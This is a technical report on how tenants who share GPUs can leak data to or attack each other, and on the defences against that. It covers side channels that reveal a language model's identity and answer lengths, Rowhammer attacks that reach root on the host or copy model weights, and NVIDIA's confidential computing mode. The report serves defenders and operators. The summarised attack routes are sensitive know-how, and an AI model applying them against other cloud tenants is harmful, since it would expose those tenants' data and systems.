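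An attacker can also use the rhythm of launches to tell how long an answer is. A language model first processes the whole prompt at once, then generates the answer one token at a time. Launches are sparser in the first stage than in the second, so the attacker can see when the answer begins and ends. For GPT-Neo answers of 30 to 100 tokens, the researchers got the exact token count right 97.4% of the time. They could also estimate the prompt's length, although this is very difficult with some models that process prompts very quickly, such as Llama 3.2 1B. An attacker may be able to guess the type of task from the two lengths, since a summary usually has a long prompt and a short answer.

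The token count is this accurate only if the victim handles one prompt at a time. Services often process prompts in batches, and the answers then end at different times. The attacker sees a set of lengths but can't reliably match them to prompts. The researchers argue that MIG slices mostly serve light loads, where a batch size of one is common. That is plausible for a personal assistant but less so for a busy service, which can do more work per GPU by batching.

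Other tenants make the attack harder, because their kernel launches also cause barriers and the attacker can't tell whose they are. The main experiments had only an attacker and a victim on the GPU. When the researchers added one more workload, the covert channel's capacity fell to between 0.97 and 1.30 kilobits per second, depending on how often the workload launched kernels. With two more, it fell to between 0.77 and 0.93, the lowest of which is still about half the original capacity. An H100 can have up to seven slices, though, so a victim might have five neighbours besides the attacker. Capacity is also only a rough guide to the side channel, since counting tokens exactly may require a cleaner signal than sending a message.

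The H200, another Hopper GPU, leaked in the same way. On the older A100 and A30, barriers also cross between slices, but launching a kernel doesn't trigger them, so the covert channel works but the side-channel attacks don't, except perhaps against programs that copy memory very often. The newer generation is less private than the older one in this respect. Changing the driver or CUDA version made no difference on either generation.

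A tenant has a few defences, all with drawbacks. It can rent a second slice and use it to issue barriers at random, which hides the real signal but takes up hardware that could do useful work. It can issue the extra barriers from its main program instead, but barriers slow memory operations in their own slice much more than in other slices. It can also combine many short kernels into a few long ones, which leaves less to observe and may make the program faster, but this takes a lot of engineering, and NVIDIA's closed-source libraries use short kernels.

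A language service could also hide the length of its answers by adding dummy tokens. If answers range from 30 to 100 tokens, an attacker who learns the exact length gains at most log₂ 71, or about 6.1, bits of information per answer. Padding each answer to the next multiple of 32 tokens would leave only four possible lengths, and so at most 2 bits. This would add an average of about 16 tokens per answer if all the lengths were equally common. The dummy tokens would have to take as long to generate as real ones, and they would not hide which model was running.

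NVIDIA gave the researchers no details of any fix for Hopper, but said that its newer Blackwell GPUs have stronger MIG isolation, which weakens the signal relative to the noise. An attacker can often make up for a weaker signal by taking more measurements, so Blackwell still needs testing before the problem can be considered solved. The researchers couldn't test MIG together with GPU-CC, NVIDIA's confidential computing mode, because NVIDIA had not released the driver for that combination.

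The researchers also did not test AMD's design, because they had no access to an MI300X, whose chiplet partitions resemble MIG slices. They sent their findings to AMD, which investigated internally and said it would advise customers to keep following its existing guidance on side channels. This response does not settle whether AMD's partitions leak in a similar way.

### Earlier leaks between MIG slices

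*TunneLs for Bootlegging* (Zhang, Allen and colleagues, 2023) described an attack on MIG before *Behind Bars* did. A GPU program uses virtual addresses, which the GPU has to translate into physical locations in memory. Looking up a translation is slow, so the GPU keeps recent ones in small caches called translation lookaside buffers (TLBs). Zhang and colleagues found that all MIG slices on the A100 and A30, both Ampere GPUs, shared the last-level TLB, although NVIDIA had described the entire memory system as partitioned.

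The researchers used the TLB to send data between slices at about 31 kilobits per second, with a 0.2% error rate. They then tried the attack on Puzl Cloud, a commercial service that rented out MIG slices. They registered several accounts, obtained three slices of the same A100 and reached the same speed. The speed fell to about 25 kilobits per second when the sender's slice was also training a neural network, but training in the third slice had no noticeable effect.

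The channel has little noise because ordinary programs rarely need the shared TLB. Each slice's own TLBs can cover up to 64 GB of memory, more than any slice had. The light use of the shared TLB helps a covert channel but makes it hard to observe a tenant who isn't cooperating. In every trial of a preliminary test, the researchers correctly identified which of six machine-learning frameworks a neighbour was using. According to Gu and colleagues, though, the side channel works only while the victim is loading a model.

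A complete fix requires new hardware, and NVIDIA says Hopper includes such a fix. For GPUs already in use, Zhang, Allen and colleagues wrote software that monitors the shared TLB and disrupts covert messages with noise. An operator with A100s can use a defence like this or give all the slices of a GPU to tenants who trust each other.

MIG also leaves the GPU's PCI Express link to the server undivided. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Veiled Pathways*, split an A100 into seven slices and found that the time to copy data into one slice rose roughly in proportion to the number of slices copying at once. They used this slowdown to send data between slices at 6.8 kilobits per second, with an error rate of 3.3%. As a side channel, the link mainly exposes tenants who move a lot of data, for example during training or when a model is too large for the slice's memory. Gu and colleagues point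 out that a model that fits in memory uses the link very little while answering prompts, and that other devices in the server add noise. Reserving a fixed share of the link for each slice should remove most of the leak, but would waste capacity whenever a slice had nothing to copy.

Some shared properties are even harder to divide. A GPU's memory normally runs at one clock speed, which rises when a program is active. Miao and colleagues had one program send a message to another on an RTX 3080, a consumer GPU, by controlling how long the memory stayed at high speed. Partitioning the memory would not prevent this, but the channel carried only half a bit per second. The researchers also identified with 89% accuracy which of 40 websites a user was visiting, by checking how busy the GPU's video decoder was.

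These last two attacks did not cross a MIG boundary. The programs shared the GPU through MPS, an NVIDIA feature that runs several programs at once without partitioning the hardware. Zhang, Allen and colleagues warn that clouds should not use MPS to separate tenants who distrust each other. The attacker read the clock speed and the decoder's activity through NVIDIA's ordinary monitoring interface, so an operator could probably stop both attacks by restricting access to that interface.

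### Traces in a shared vGPU

When a GPU switches from one time-sliced vGPU to the next, the TLB still holds traces of the previous tenant. *Exploiting TLBs in Virtualized GPUs for Cross-VM Side-Channel Attacks* (Jin, Guo and Zhang, 2026) shows that one virtual machine can use these traces to observe another.

The attacker fills the GPU's last-level TLB with its own translations and waits for the neighbour's turn. On its next turn, it times its memory accesses to find which translations the neighbour pushed out. Graphics programs use almost every part of the TLB in a single turn, so the researchers measured how many translations the neighbour had replaced in each of 256 groups of eight, not just whether it had used a group. One round of measurement took about a tenth of a millisecond, while the shortest turn they recorded lasted about a millisecond.

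NVIDIA's software limits how vGPU programs can allocate memory, which made the TLB hard to fill, but the researchers found a workaround and confirmed that it was available on Microsoft Azure, Vultr and Alibaba Cloud. Operating systems commonly randomise the addresses a program uses, which makes its memory accesses harder to interpret. This had no effect under vGPU, where a GPU program used the same virtual addresses every time, so its access pattern was easier to recognise.

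Jin and colleagues tested the attack on their own server with an A10, a GPU that several clouds offer through vGPU. Each virtual machine had a third of the GPU's memory, and the attacker had no privileges outside its own machine. In one test, the victim visited 100 popular websites in a browser on a virtual desktop. A classifier trained on recordings from a different machine identified the site with 91% average accuracy. It was right every time for 44 of the sites, but less than half the time for two. The test included no sites outside these 100.

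The other test involved Counter-Strike 2, a shooting game in which players often hide and wait for an opponent. The attacker played against the victim while renting a virtual machine on the GPU that drew the victim's screen. The attacker could tell from the TLB patterns whether the victim's character was moving or standing still. To find where the victim was hiding, the attacker approached a possible hiding place while staying out of sight and checked whether the pattern changed. This method identified the correct hiding place out of six on each of four maps. The differences in the pattern were large, but the published results cover only one hiding place per map, and the researchers had to calibrate the method for each map in advance.

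Neither test involved an AI workload. The attacker gets only one reading per turn, which may be too coarse to count tokens but enough to tell models apart. Noise may be less of a problem than on shared CPUs. The researchers argue that clouds put few tenants on each GPU and that tenants often give up expensive machines as soon as they finish, and support this with recordings from Azure and Alibaba Cloud.

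NVIDIA decided that the problem was not a bug, but said that newer GPU designs would isolate the TLB better. On current hardware, NVIDIA could eliminate this attack by clearing the TLB at the end of each turn. Every program would then have to rebuild its translations many times a second, which Jin and colleagues think may be too slow for real services. A tenant can disguise its access pattern by making random memory accesses, but this slows its work somewhat. It can also monitor its own programs for unusually frequent TLB misses, and pause its work or move elsewhere if it sees them. This may detect the published attack, but false alarms would interrupt the tenant's work.

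### Links between GPUs

A customer who rents whole GPUs may still share the links between them, such as NVIDIA's NVLink, with other customers. In *NVBleed*, Zhang, Marquez and colleagues (2025) tested two older GPUs, the P100 in a local server and the V100 in Google's cloud, and found two sources of leaks. Transfers take longer when a link is busy, and NVIDIA's performance counters, which report how much data has crossed a link, include other users' traffic.

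The researchers first studied users who had separate GPUs on the same machine. Their timing-based covert channel reached 70.59 kilobits per second with 4.78% errors on the V100, and 60.71 kilobits per second with 1.86% errors on the P100. By the formula above, both channels have a capacity of just over 50 kilobits per second. In a side-channel test, the attacker had to identify which of 18 scientific and deep-learning programs a victim was running. With timing and counters together, the best F1 score on the V100 was 97.78% when the victim used two GPUs and 85.40% when it used eight.

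The leak also crossed between virtual machines (VMs). A victim in one VM used Blender, a 3D graphics program, to draw one of 50 characters, while an attacker in another VM read the counters of its own GPU. The two VMs' GPUs were linked, but none of the victim's data travelled over that link. The attacker's counters still changed with the victim's traffic, and a classifier identified the character with an F1 score of 88.57%.

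The researchers rented four V100s from Google as a single instance and created the two virtual machines inside it themselves, so they did not attack another customer. The experiment shows that the hardware can leak information between virtual machines, but not that Google gives linked GPUs to different customers. The researchers left newer versions of NVLink, and the NVSwitch chips that connect GPUs in many newer servers, for future work.

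NVIDIA's newer drivers can stop ordinary users from reading the counters, but an attacker who controls a whole virtual machine can install an older driver. Even with readings limited to one per second, the attack had an F1 score above 40% for the 50 characters, while guessing would be right about 2% of the time. Blocking the counters completely doesn't protect users who share a machine, because timing alone gave a score above 83%. But between virtual machines, the attacker can't compete with the victim for the link, so a block that tenants couldn't undo would probably stop the attack there.

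Restricting precise clocks is a weaker defence. Attackers can build substitutes, and honest users need accurate clocks to measure their programs' performance.

### Activity and contents

All the side channels above reveal a tenant's activity, but none lets a neighbour read model weights, prompts or answers. Activity can still be sensitive, because some services choose a model based on the prompt's content, so identifying the model reveals something about the prompt. Gu and colleagues add that an attacker who knows the model can prepare inputs that exploit its weaknesses.

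Covert channels can carry a tenant's data, but only if malicious code in the victim's slice already has access to it. At 1.57 kilobits per second, the fastest rate in *Behind Bars*, sending a 256-bit encryption key takes about a sixth of a second. Sending the weights of a model with 1.3 billion parameters, at two bytes each, would take about five months. Even over the Ampere TLB channel, at 31 kilobits per second, it would take nearly eight days. Covert channels are therefore a much greater threat to keys and short texts than to large models.

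A neighbour can read a tenant's data directly if the device doesn't clear memory before reusing it. *LeftoverLocals* (2024), by Tyler Sorensen and Heidy Khlaaf, demonstrated this. GPUs have a small, fast local memory that compute units use as scratch space while a kernel runs. On some GPUs from AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination, a kernel could read what an earlier kernel from another program had left there. The attacker's program repeatedly copied this memory while another program on the same computer ran a language model, and recovered enough data to reconstruct the model's answers. NVIDIA's GPUs were not affected.

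This flaw was easier to fix than a timing leak, because the device only has to clear the memory before another program can use it. Apple fixed it in its newer processors, and Qualcomm and Imagination released software updates for some of their products. AMD announced a mode that clears local memory between programs and stops them from running on the GPU at the same time. Administrators have to turn it on, and using it loses some of the benefit of sharing. Erasing a slice's main memory when a tenant leaves would not have prevented the leak, which occurred in local memory while both programs were active.

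Attackers can also expose tenants' data by exploiting software flaws or by using Rowhammer, which changes stored bits by repeatedly accessing nearby memory. These attacks break the isolation rather than only observing its side effects.

| Study | What leaked | Boundary | Hardware | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues | Activity: the model and the length of its answers | MIG slices | H100 and H200; only the covert channel on A100 and A30 | The attacker has recorded the model before; one prompt at a time for exact lengths |
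| Jin and colleagues | Activity: websites, and hiding places in a game | Virtual machines with time-sliced vGPUs | A10 | The attacker has recorded the websites or calibrated the method for the map |
| Zhang, Marquez and colleagues, same machine | Activity: programs and 3D characters | Users with separate GPUs | P100 and V100 | The users share an NVLink connection |
| Zhang, Marquez and colleagues, separate machines | Activity: 3D characters | Virtual machines with separate GPUs | V100 | A link connects the GPUs; the attacker can read its counters |
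| Zhang, Allen and colleagues | Activity: the machine-learning framework; any data through the covert channel | MIG slices | A100 and A30 | Malicious code in the victim's slice for the covert channel |
| Miao and colleagues, PCI Express | Any data through the covert channel | MIG slices | A100 | Malicious code in the victim's slice |
| Miao and colleagues, memory clock | Short messages | Programs sharing a GPU through MPS | RTX 3080 | Cooperating programs; access to the monitoring interface |
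| Sorensen and Khlaaf | Contents: a language model's answers | Programs on one GPU | Some AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination GPUs | The device doesn't clear its local memory |

Every attack in the table requires the attacker to be on the victim's GPU or on one linked to it. An honest operator can therefore prevent all of these attacks between customers by never placing two customers on the same GPU or on linked GPUs. A large customer can still divide its GPUs among its own teams, but a small one would have to pay for a whole GPU that it might leave mostly idle.

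## Can a tenant break into the controller?

On some systems a tenant can take over the controller, and the operator's good behaviour then protects nobody. In 2025, security researchers escaped from a GPU container to the host. In 2026, other researchers used an ordinary GPU program to flip bits in the GPU's memory and gain full control of a server. These bit-flip attacks work on certain NVIDIA workstation and desktop cards, and none has crossed from one MIG slice or VF to another.

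### Why one flaw exposes every tenant

A bug in the controller can expose every tenant on the device, because an intruder there gains the operator's powers over all the slices, whereas a bug in one tenant's software usually exposes only that tenant. The controller is also hard to shield from attack, since it must accept requests from all the tenants, and any of them can send a malformed one.

The risk to each tenant therefore grows with the number of neighbours. Suppose the controller has a flaw that any tenant could exploit, and each tenant has a probability p of being malicious or under an intruder's control. If n tenants share the controller and these events are independent, the chance that at least one of a given tenant's neighbours is hostile is

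1 − (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹.

With p at 1%, a tenant in one of seven MIG slices has six neighbours and a risk of about 6%. If the same host software controls eight such GPUs, the tenant has 55 neighbours and a risk of about 42%. The 1% is only an illustration, but the comparison shows why the number of tenants under one controller matters more than the number of slices on one chip.

### Four routes to the controller

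A tenant's starting point determines which part of the system it can attack first:

- Tenant's driver in a virtual machine → vGPU manager → hypervisor's host → every virtual machine on the server
- Tenant's container → software that connects containers to GPUs → root on the host → every container and GPU on the server
- Tenant's GPU program → page tables in GPU memory → other tenants' GPU memory → host's GPU driver → root on the host
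- Tenant's driver or program → device firmware → every slice of the device, and possibly the host's driver

The first two routes depend on software bugs. The third can start with a physical weakness in the memory chips, which no software update can remove. The fourth is the hardest for outsiders to assess, because manufacturers rarely publish their firmware's source code.

### Flaws in the controller's software and firmware

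NVIDIA's security bulletin of July 2025 lists two serious flaws in its Virtual GPU Manager, tracked as CVE-2025-23283 and CVE-2025-23284. Both could let a malicious guest make the manager write past the end of a buffer. The attacker needed only a virtual machine with a vGPU, which is what the operator sells. NVIDIA listed code execution, higher privileges and access to data among the possible results. In January 2026 it disclosed another flaw in the manager, CVE-2025-33220, which let a guest trigger the use of memory that the manager had already freed. Neither bulletin reports an actual attack.

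NVIDIA fixed all three flaws in new versions of its software. A tenant can't install these versions because the manager runs on the operator's host. To update it, the operator may have to move or stop every virtual machine on a server.

In July 2025, Wiz, a cloud security company, publicly demonstrated the container route with a flaw called NVIDIAScape (CVE-2025-23266) in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit. The toolkit prepares containers to use the host's GPUs, and part of it runs as root on the host. That part accepted settings from the tenant's container image, and a malicious image could use them to run its own code outside the container. An attacker who could run an image of their choice on a vulnerable host, as many AI services allow, could gain root on that host and access the data and models of every other tenant there. NVIDIA fixed the flaw in version 1.17.8 of the toolkit.

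A patch can also be incomplete. Wiz found an earlier escape in the same toolkit in 2024 (CVE-2024-0132), and NVIDIA issued a second fix in February 2025 after researchers bypassed the first.

AMD's 2025 bulletins include a firmware flaw, CVE-2025-0034. Security software for AMD's GPUs did not properly check a command for dividing a device under SR-IOV, so a malformed command could read or write beyond the intended memory. Such commands normally come from the operator's side, so a tenant with only a VF would probably need other privileges first. The flaw still matters to tenants because an intruder who has reached the host might use it to get into a layer that reinstalling the host's software would not clean.

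### How memory access can flip bits

Memory chips store bits as small electric charges arranged in rows. Activating one row many times in quick succession can drain charge from nearby rows until some of their bits change, an effect called Rowhammer. The attacker never writes to the affected row, so the usual checks on memory access do not stop the attack. The chips refresh every row many times a second, and many also detect frequently activated rows and refresh their neighbours early. An attack has to avoid this detection and change a bit before the next refresh.

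In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) demonstrated Rowhammer on a discrete GPU, after a decade of research on CPUs. They tested four banks (independently operating sections of memory) on each of three cards. They found eight bit flips on an RTX A6000, a workstation card with GDDR6 memory, and none on a laptop RTX 3080 or a data-centre A100. Flipping the A6000's most vulnerable bit took about 12,300 activations of a nearby row within one 23-millisecond refresh period.

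One bit flip can ruin a neural network. Many models store each weight as a 16-bit number, with five bits for the exponent, which sets the number's scale. Changing the highest exponent bit from 0 to 1 usually multiplies the weight by 2¹⁶, so a weight of 0.01 becomes about 655. In *GPUHammer*, a flip in this position cut the accuracy of five image-recognition models from 57–80% to about 0.1%. Flips in less important bits had almost no effect. The attacker and the victim took turns on the same GPU, and the attack relied on a memory allocator that quickly gave the attacker's freed memory to the victim.

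The attack could damage the victim's model but could not read it or take control of the GPU. Error correction, which the researchers had switched off, would have repaired its single-bit flips. NVIDIA recommended that customers turn on error correction, as TechRepublic's *NVIDIA Issues Advisory After Demo of First Rowhammer Attack on GPUs* reported.

### From a flipped bit to the host

Page tables are a much more valuable target than model weights because they map virtual addresses to physical ones, and so determine which memory a program can reach. NVIDIA's GPUs keep these tables in GPU memory, where Rowhammer can alter them. If a flipped bit makes an entry in the attacker's page table point to another page table, the attacker may be able to rewrite that second table and map any part of the GPU's memory into its own program.

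Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *GPUBreach*, did this on an A6000 with error correction off. Their program could read and change the memory of other processes that shared the GPU. In one experiment, it recovered a whole secret key in 44 of 1,000 attempts, although NVIDIA's cryptography library kept the key in GPU memory for only a fraction of a millisecond. In another, it changed a single instruction in a widely used mathematics library, which reduced the accuracy of all five image-recognition models they tested to about 0.1%. The models' weights did not change, so checking them would not have revealed the cause. The researchers also copied weights from a language model while it was serving requests.

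The attack then moved from the GPU to the host. A page-table entry can refer to the server's memory as well as the GPU's, so an attacker who controls the tables can send DMA requests to the server. The IOMMU limits these requests but still allows access to some memory, including buffers that the GPU's own processors use to send messages to NVIDIA's driver. The driver used some values in those messages without checking them, so a false value could make the driver write outside a buffer in the host's kernel. The attacker used this to become root.

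The IOMMU worked as designed in this attack. It kept the GPU out of the rest of the server's memory but could not make the contents of the permitted buffers safe. Lin and colleagues found the driver weaknesses in versions from 545.23.08 to 580.95.05. They confirmed the host part of the attack on an L4 and a laptop RTX 3080 by simulating the bit flips, which they could not produce on those cards. Any other way to corrupt the right GPU memory could therefore lead to the same result. The attack assumes that the intruder can learn certain kernel addresses through a separate leak.

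The attacks in two other papers from 2026 reached the host more directly but needed the IOMMU to be off. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) notes that it is off by default in many servers' firmware. In *GDDRHammer*, Hu, Brown and colleagues gained access to all of the server's memory in an average of 63 seconds over 100 trials, after mapping the card's weak bits.

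Their larger contribution was a survey of 25 cards. Bits flipped on 16 of the 17 A6000s, from the Ampere generation, but on none of the eight RTX 6000 cards from the newer Ada generation. The vulnerable A6000s averaged 1,032 flips per gigabyte and ranged from 233 to 4,051, so a test of one card is a poor guide to another of the same model. On the researchers' own A6000, their method caused about 95 flips per bank, while GPUHammer's caused fewer than three.

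In *GeForge*, Wan, Guo and colleagues extended the attacks to the RTX 3060, a common desktop card. They attacked the page directory, the level above the final page table, which let them substitute a false page table for a real one. Schneier on Security reports a total of 1,171 bit flips on the RTX 3060 and 202 on a second card. Like GDDRHammer, GeForge could read and write all of the GPU's memory, but could do the same to the host's memory only when the IOMMU was off.

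### Why error correction stopped being enough

Error-correcting code (ECC) memory stores check bits alongside the data. On the A6000, each block of 16 bytes appears to have one byte of check bits. The GPU can repair one flipped bit in a block and normally detects two, but it may mistake three flips for one and change the wrong bit. ECC uses about 6% of the card's memory, and in *GPUHammer* it slowed machine-learning programs by 3% to 10%. Some operators leave it off for these reasons. *GPUBreach* reports that two cloud providers rented out A6000 and A4000 cards with ECC off by default.

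ECC was an effective defence as long as flips were rare. If F flips fall at random among N blocks, about F²/(2N) blocks get two flips. A gigabyte holds about 67 million blocks. GDDRHammer achieved 758 flips per gigabyte on its own test card, and at that rate a 48 GB A6000 would have about a one-in-five chance of containing a double flip. But the number of double flips grows with the square of the total number of flips, so an attack that causes 150 times as many flips would cause more than 20,000 times as many double flips.

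In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) achieved an increase of that size. With ECC off, they caused 114,488 flips per gigabyte on an A6000, 377,552 on an A5000, 75,024 on an A4500 and 72,768 on an A4000. The random model predicts about 49 double flips in the half-gigabyte they tested on the A6000, and they found 53. Across all four cards, they found 387 double flips and two triple flips. The extra flips also made the attack faster. With ECC off, the GPUBreach method took nearly 22 hours on their A6000 with GPUHammer's access pattern and about a minute with GPUThor's.

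The researchers could enable ECC only on the A6000, because the other three cards belonged to a cloud provider that did not allow it. The paper demonstrates root access with ECC enabled on that card alone, although The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* describes it for all four. In four banks of the A6000, the attack caused 94 errors that ECC detected but could not repair and one that it failed to detect.

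Each detected error stops every program on the card and forces a reset. Hammering caused one such error about every 1.02 hours. If a cloud server takes 0.3 hours to recover, the card is out of service about 23% of the time (0.3/(1.02 + 0.3)). On the more vulnerable A5000, the researchers estimate an error every 20 minutes, which by the same calculation would take the card out of service nearly half the time. Repeated errors also use up a bank's spare rows, and after 18 hours the A6000 met NVIDIA's criteria for replacement as a defective card.

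Lin and colleagues used the undetected error to become root on the host with both ECC and the IOMMU on. Even after a detected error, GPU programs kept running for about 10 milliseconds before the GPU shut down, which was long enough to take over the host if the IOMMU was off. ECC made the attack slower. Finding suitable bits on the A6000 took about four days, though the attack itself then took less than two minutes.

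| Attack | Cards with flips | Flips per GB, ECC off | Most serious result | Effect of ECC | Effect of the IOMMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | A6000 | 16 | Ruined a neighbour's model | Stops it | None; the attack stays on the GPU |
| GPUBreach | A6000 | 45 | Root on the host | Stops it | Does not stop it |
| GDDRHammer | 16 of 17 A6000s | 233–4,051 | Access to all host memory | Corrects its single flips | Protects host memory, not GPU memory |
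| GeForge | RTX 3060, A6000 | 18 on the A6000 | Root on the host | Corrects its single flips | Protects host memory, not GPU memory |
| GPUThor | A4000, A4500, A5000, A6000 | 72,768–377,552 | Root on the host with ECC on (A6000 only) | Slows it and causes crashes | Stops the version that uses detected errors, but not the undetected one |

### High-bandwidth memory and slice boundaries

None of these attacks flipped a bit in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory in most data-centre AI accelerators. GPUHammer failed on an A100, and GPUThor failed on an A30. GPUThor also failed on several cards without HBM, including the A10, L4 and L40 server cards. None of the five papers reports a test on an H100, a Blackwell data-centre GPU or any AMD accelerator.

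These failures are weak evidence that HBM is safe. Lin and colleagues report that researchers using specialised test equipment have flipped bits in HBM2 chips after about 20,000 activations, compared with 12,300 on the A6000. HBM is therefore not immune, though an attacker's program may be unable to activate its rows quickly enough or avoid its built-in defences. Error correction inside newer HBM chips can also hide single flips from researchers without preventing double or triple ones. NVIDIA's Rowhammer notice covers Hopper and Blackwell products as well as older ones. GPUThor is a further reason for caution, since it increased the number of flips on one card 7,000-fold within about a year of the first attack.

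No published attack crosses a MIG boundary either. MIG gives each slice separate memory channels, so a tenant's memory rows are never next to its neighbour's, and Lin and colleagues conclude that their attack on a neighbour's model would fail under MIG. That argument does not fully cover attacks on page tables, because a tenant might flip a bit in its own page table, inside its own slice, so that the entry points to another slice. It is not known whether the hardware would block that access, and *GPUBreach* lists MIG as "unknown".

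The position is similar for virtual machines that share a GPU. The GPUBreach attack needs unified virtual memory, a feature that lets the CPU and GPU use the same addresses. NVIDIA disables this feature when several vGPUs take turns on one GPU, which blocks GPUBreach. GDDRHammer positions page tables by a different method and may not need the feature, but the paper demonstrates its attack on a GPU attached directly to the host. None of the five papers demonstrates an attack from one VF to another.

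### What each defence stops

Patches fix known bugs in the vGPU manager, the Container Toolkit and the firmware, but only once the operator installs them. They can't repair the memory chips, but they could make bit flips much less useful to an attacker. NVIDIA could change its driver to check every value that comes from the GPU, which would block GPUBreach's route to the host even if an attacker controlled the GPU's memory. NVIDIA could also keep page tables physically far from tenants' data. An operator that relies on CVE lists may overlook the problem, because GPUThor had no CVE number when OSG (2026), a research computing consortium, warned its members about it in August.

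Error correction (ECC) is still worth its overhead on cards with GDDR6 memory. It stops the weaker attacks and turns most double bit flips into crashes. It also helps the operator detect attacks, since a sudden rise in corrected errors may mean that somebody is hammering the memory, although the counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors. Operators should not treat ECC as a boundary between tenants on the Ampere cards that GPUThor affects. ECC also doesn't protect against bugs in the vGPU manager or the Container Toolkit.

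Separate virtual machines are the best defence against container escapes. If each tenant's containers run inside that tenant's own virtual machine, an escape like NVIDIAScape reaches only that tenant's kernel. The same applies to the GPUBreach attack when the operator passes a whole GPU through to the virtual machine, because the vulnerable driver then runs inside a machine the tenant already controls. The protection is weaker with vGPUs, because all the tenants' virtual machines send requests to one manager on the host.

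Allocating whole GPUs prevents a tenant from hammering a neighbour's memory or reading it through altered page tables. It also removes the need for a vGPU manager, but only if the operator passes the device through. Two customers whose containers have separate GPUs on one host still share its kernel, GPU driver and Container Toolkit, so either could attack the other through the host.

For tenants who distrust each other, the safest of these arrangements is therefore to give each one a whole GPU, passed through to a separate virtual machine, with the IOMMU and ECC on. A tenant could still try to attack the device's firmware or the hypervisor. If it managed to alter the firmware, it could leave malicious code behind for the next customer, so the operator should reset the GPU and verify its firmware before renting it out again.

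## Can a whole GPU be closed to the host that runs it?

A tenant's data on a whole GPU can mostly be closed to the host. GPU-CC, NVIDIA's confidential computing mode, is designed to stop the host from reading or altering the model, prompts and answers that a tenant processes on the GPU. The host can still observe some of the tenant's activity, and it can reset the GPU or refuse to provide it. The protection hardly slows the GPU's own calculations, but it can greatly slow data transfer between the CPU and the GPU.

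Without GPU-CC, the host can read both the GPU's memory and the virtual machine's. GPU-CC therefore works only with a confidential virtual machine (CVM), whose memory the processor encrypts with a key that the host never receives. Intel's technology for this is TDX, and AMD's is SEV-SNP. NVIDIA's GPU driver runs inside the CVM, so no driver on the host has the powers of AMD's GIM or Intel's Xe.

### Earlier designs

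*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) recounts how academic researchers proposed protected GPUs several years before NVIDIA sold one. Graviton (2018) changed the GPU's command processor, which receives work from the CPU, but its designers could test it only in emulation because NVIDIA's hardware was closed to them. HIX (2019) instead changed the connection between the CPU and the GPU, but had no defence against an attacker who tapped PCI Express or the GPU's memory. SAGE and Honeycomb, both from 2023, needed no new hardware. SAGE used a protected program on the CPU to establish trust in the GPU, and Honeycomb analysed GPU programs before they ran.

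NVIDIA could change its own chips, and it started from a feature for playing films, which keeps decoded video in an area of GPU memory that most of the chip can't copy data out of. A limited preview on the A100 kept a tenant's data secret but did not protect the tenant's code. The H100 was the first commercial GPU to protect both.

### Starting the GPU in confidential mode

Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud (2023), in *Hopper Confidential Computing*, describe how the operator and the tenant prepare one GPU for one CVM:

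1. The host writes the chosen mode into the GPU's settings memory and resets the GPU. A running GPU can't change its mode.
2. The GPU's firmware erases the memory, registers and keys of the previous session. The host can't reach the GPU's memory until the firmware has finished.
3. The firmware sets up a firewall around the GPU's registers and memory, then enables the PCI Express connection.
4. The tenant's CVM loads NVIDIA's driver, which agrees on encryption keys with the GPU.
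5. The tenant obtains a signed report on the GPU's identity and settings and checks it.
6. If the report is correct, the tenant marks the GPU as ready, and CUDA programs can run.

The host controls step 1, so it could leave the protections off, but the report in step 5 would show it. The report also shows whether the GPU is in its development mode, which makes the performance counters available again. A tenant should not send real data to a GPU in that mode.

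The GPU runs only firmware that NVIDIA has signed. According to Gu, Valdez and colleagues, a processor called the FSP starts first and checks the code of a second processor, the GSP, which manages the rest of the GPU. The tenant's driver supplies the GSP's code through memory that the host can alter. The GPU copies this code into its own memory before checking the signature, so the host should not be able to swap it after the check. A valid signature shows that the firmware came from NVIDIA, but not that it is free of bugs.

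The firewall removes the host's most direct route to a tenant's data. Without GPU-CC, an administrator can read and change the GPU's memory and control registers through address windows on PCI Express. The firewall closes the windows onto protected memory, which is most of the GPU's memory, and hides most of the registers. It also prevents the GPU's compute units from writing outside protected memory and requires the copy engines, which move data in and out, to encrypt whatever leaves it.

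GPU-CC also restricts maintenance access to the GPU. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, explain that it disables the GPU's hardware debugging port and performance counters. Servers also have a management controller, a separate small computer that lets technicians work on the machine remotely. Under GPU-CC, this controller can read only general information about the GPU's health.

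### Agreeing on keys

The driver and the GPU need a shared secret, but all their messages pass through equipment that the host controls. They create the secret with a Diffie–Hellman key exchange. In its simplest form, both sides know a large prime p and another number g. The driver chooses a secret a and sends gᵃ mod p, the remainder after dividing gᵃ by p. The GPU chooses a secret b and sends gᵇ mod p. Each side raises the number it received to the power of its own secret, again mod p, so both get gᵃᵇ mod p. The host sees both messages but can't feasibly calculate the shared secret from them.

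The exchange alone does not show who is at the other end. A hostile host could carry out one exchange with the driver and another with the GPU, then read everything that passed between them, so the GPU must also prove its identity.

The driver and the GPU derive separate keys from the shared secret for different types of traffic, 44 in all on an H100. The eight copy engines use 32 of them. Each engine has four keys, one for each direction of travel for ordinary programs and one for each direction for the operating system. The GSP and a security processor called SEC2 use six each.

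Most of this traffic uses AES-GCM, which encrypts each message and adds a tag. If the host changes the message, the tag no longer matches and the receiver rejects it. Both sides also count the messages and use the count in the encryption. If the host records a valid message and sends it again later, the receiver's count will have changed and the check will fail.

### Checking the GPU by attestation

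Attestation is a signed report that proves a device's identity, firmware and settings to a remote party. NVIDIA gives each GPU a unique secret key, fixed in the chip during manufacturing, and certifies the matching public key. The GPU combines this secret with measurements of its firmware to produce another key, which it uses to sign the reports. A measurement is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the measured code or setting changes.

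The program that checks the report, called the verifier, can run inside the CVM or on a remote server. Gu, Valdez and colleagues describe the version in the CVM, which first collects a chain of five certificates, each used to verify the next, from the GPU and the driver. It replaces the top certificate with its own copy, since a compromised driver could supply a false one. It then checks with an NVIDIA service whether NVIDIA has revoked any of them.

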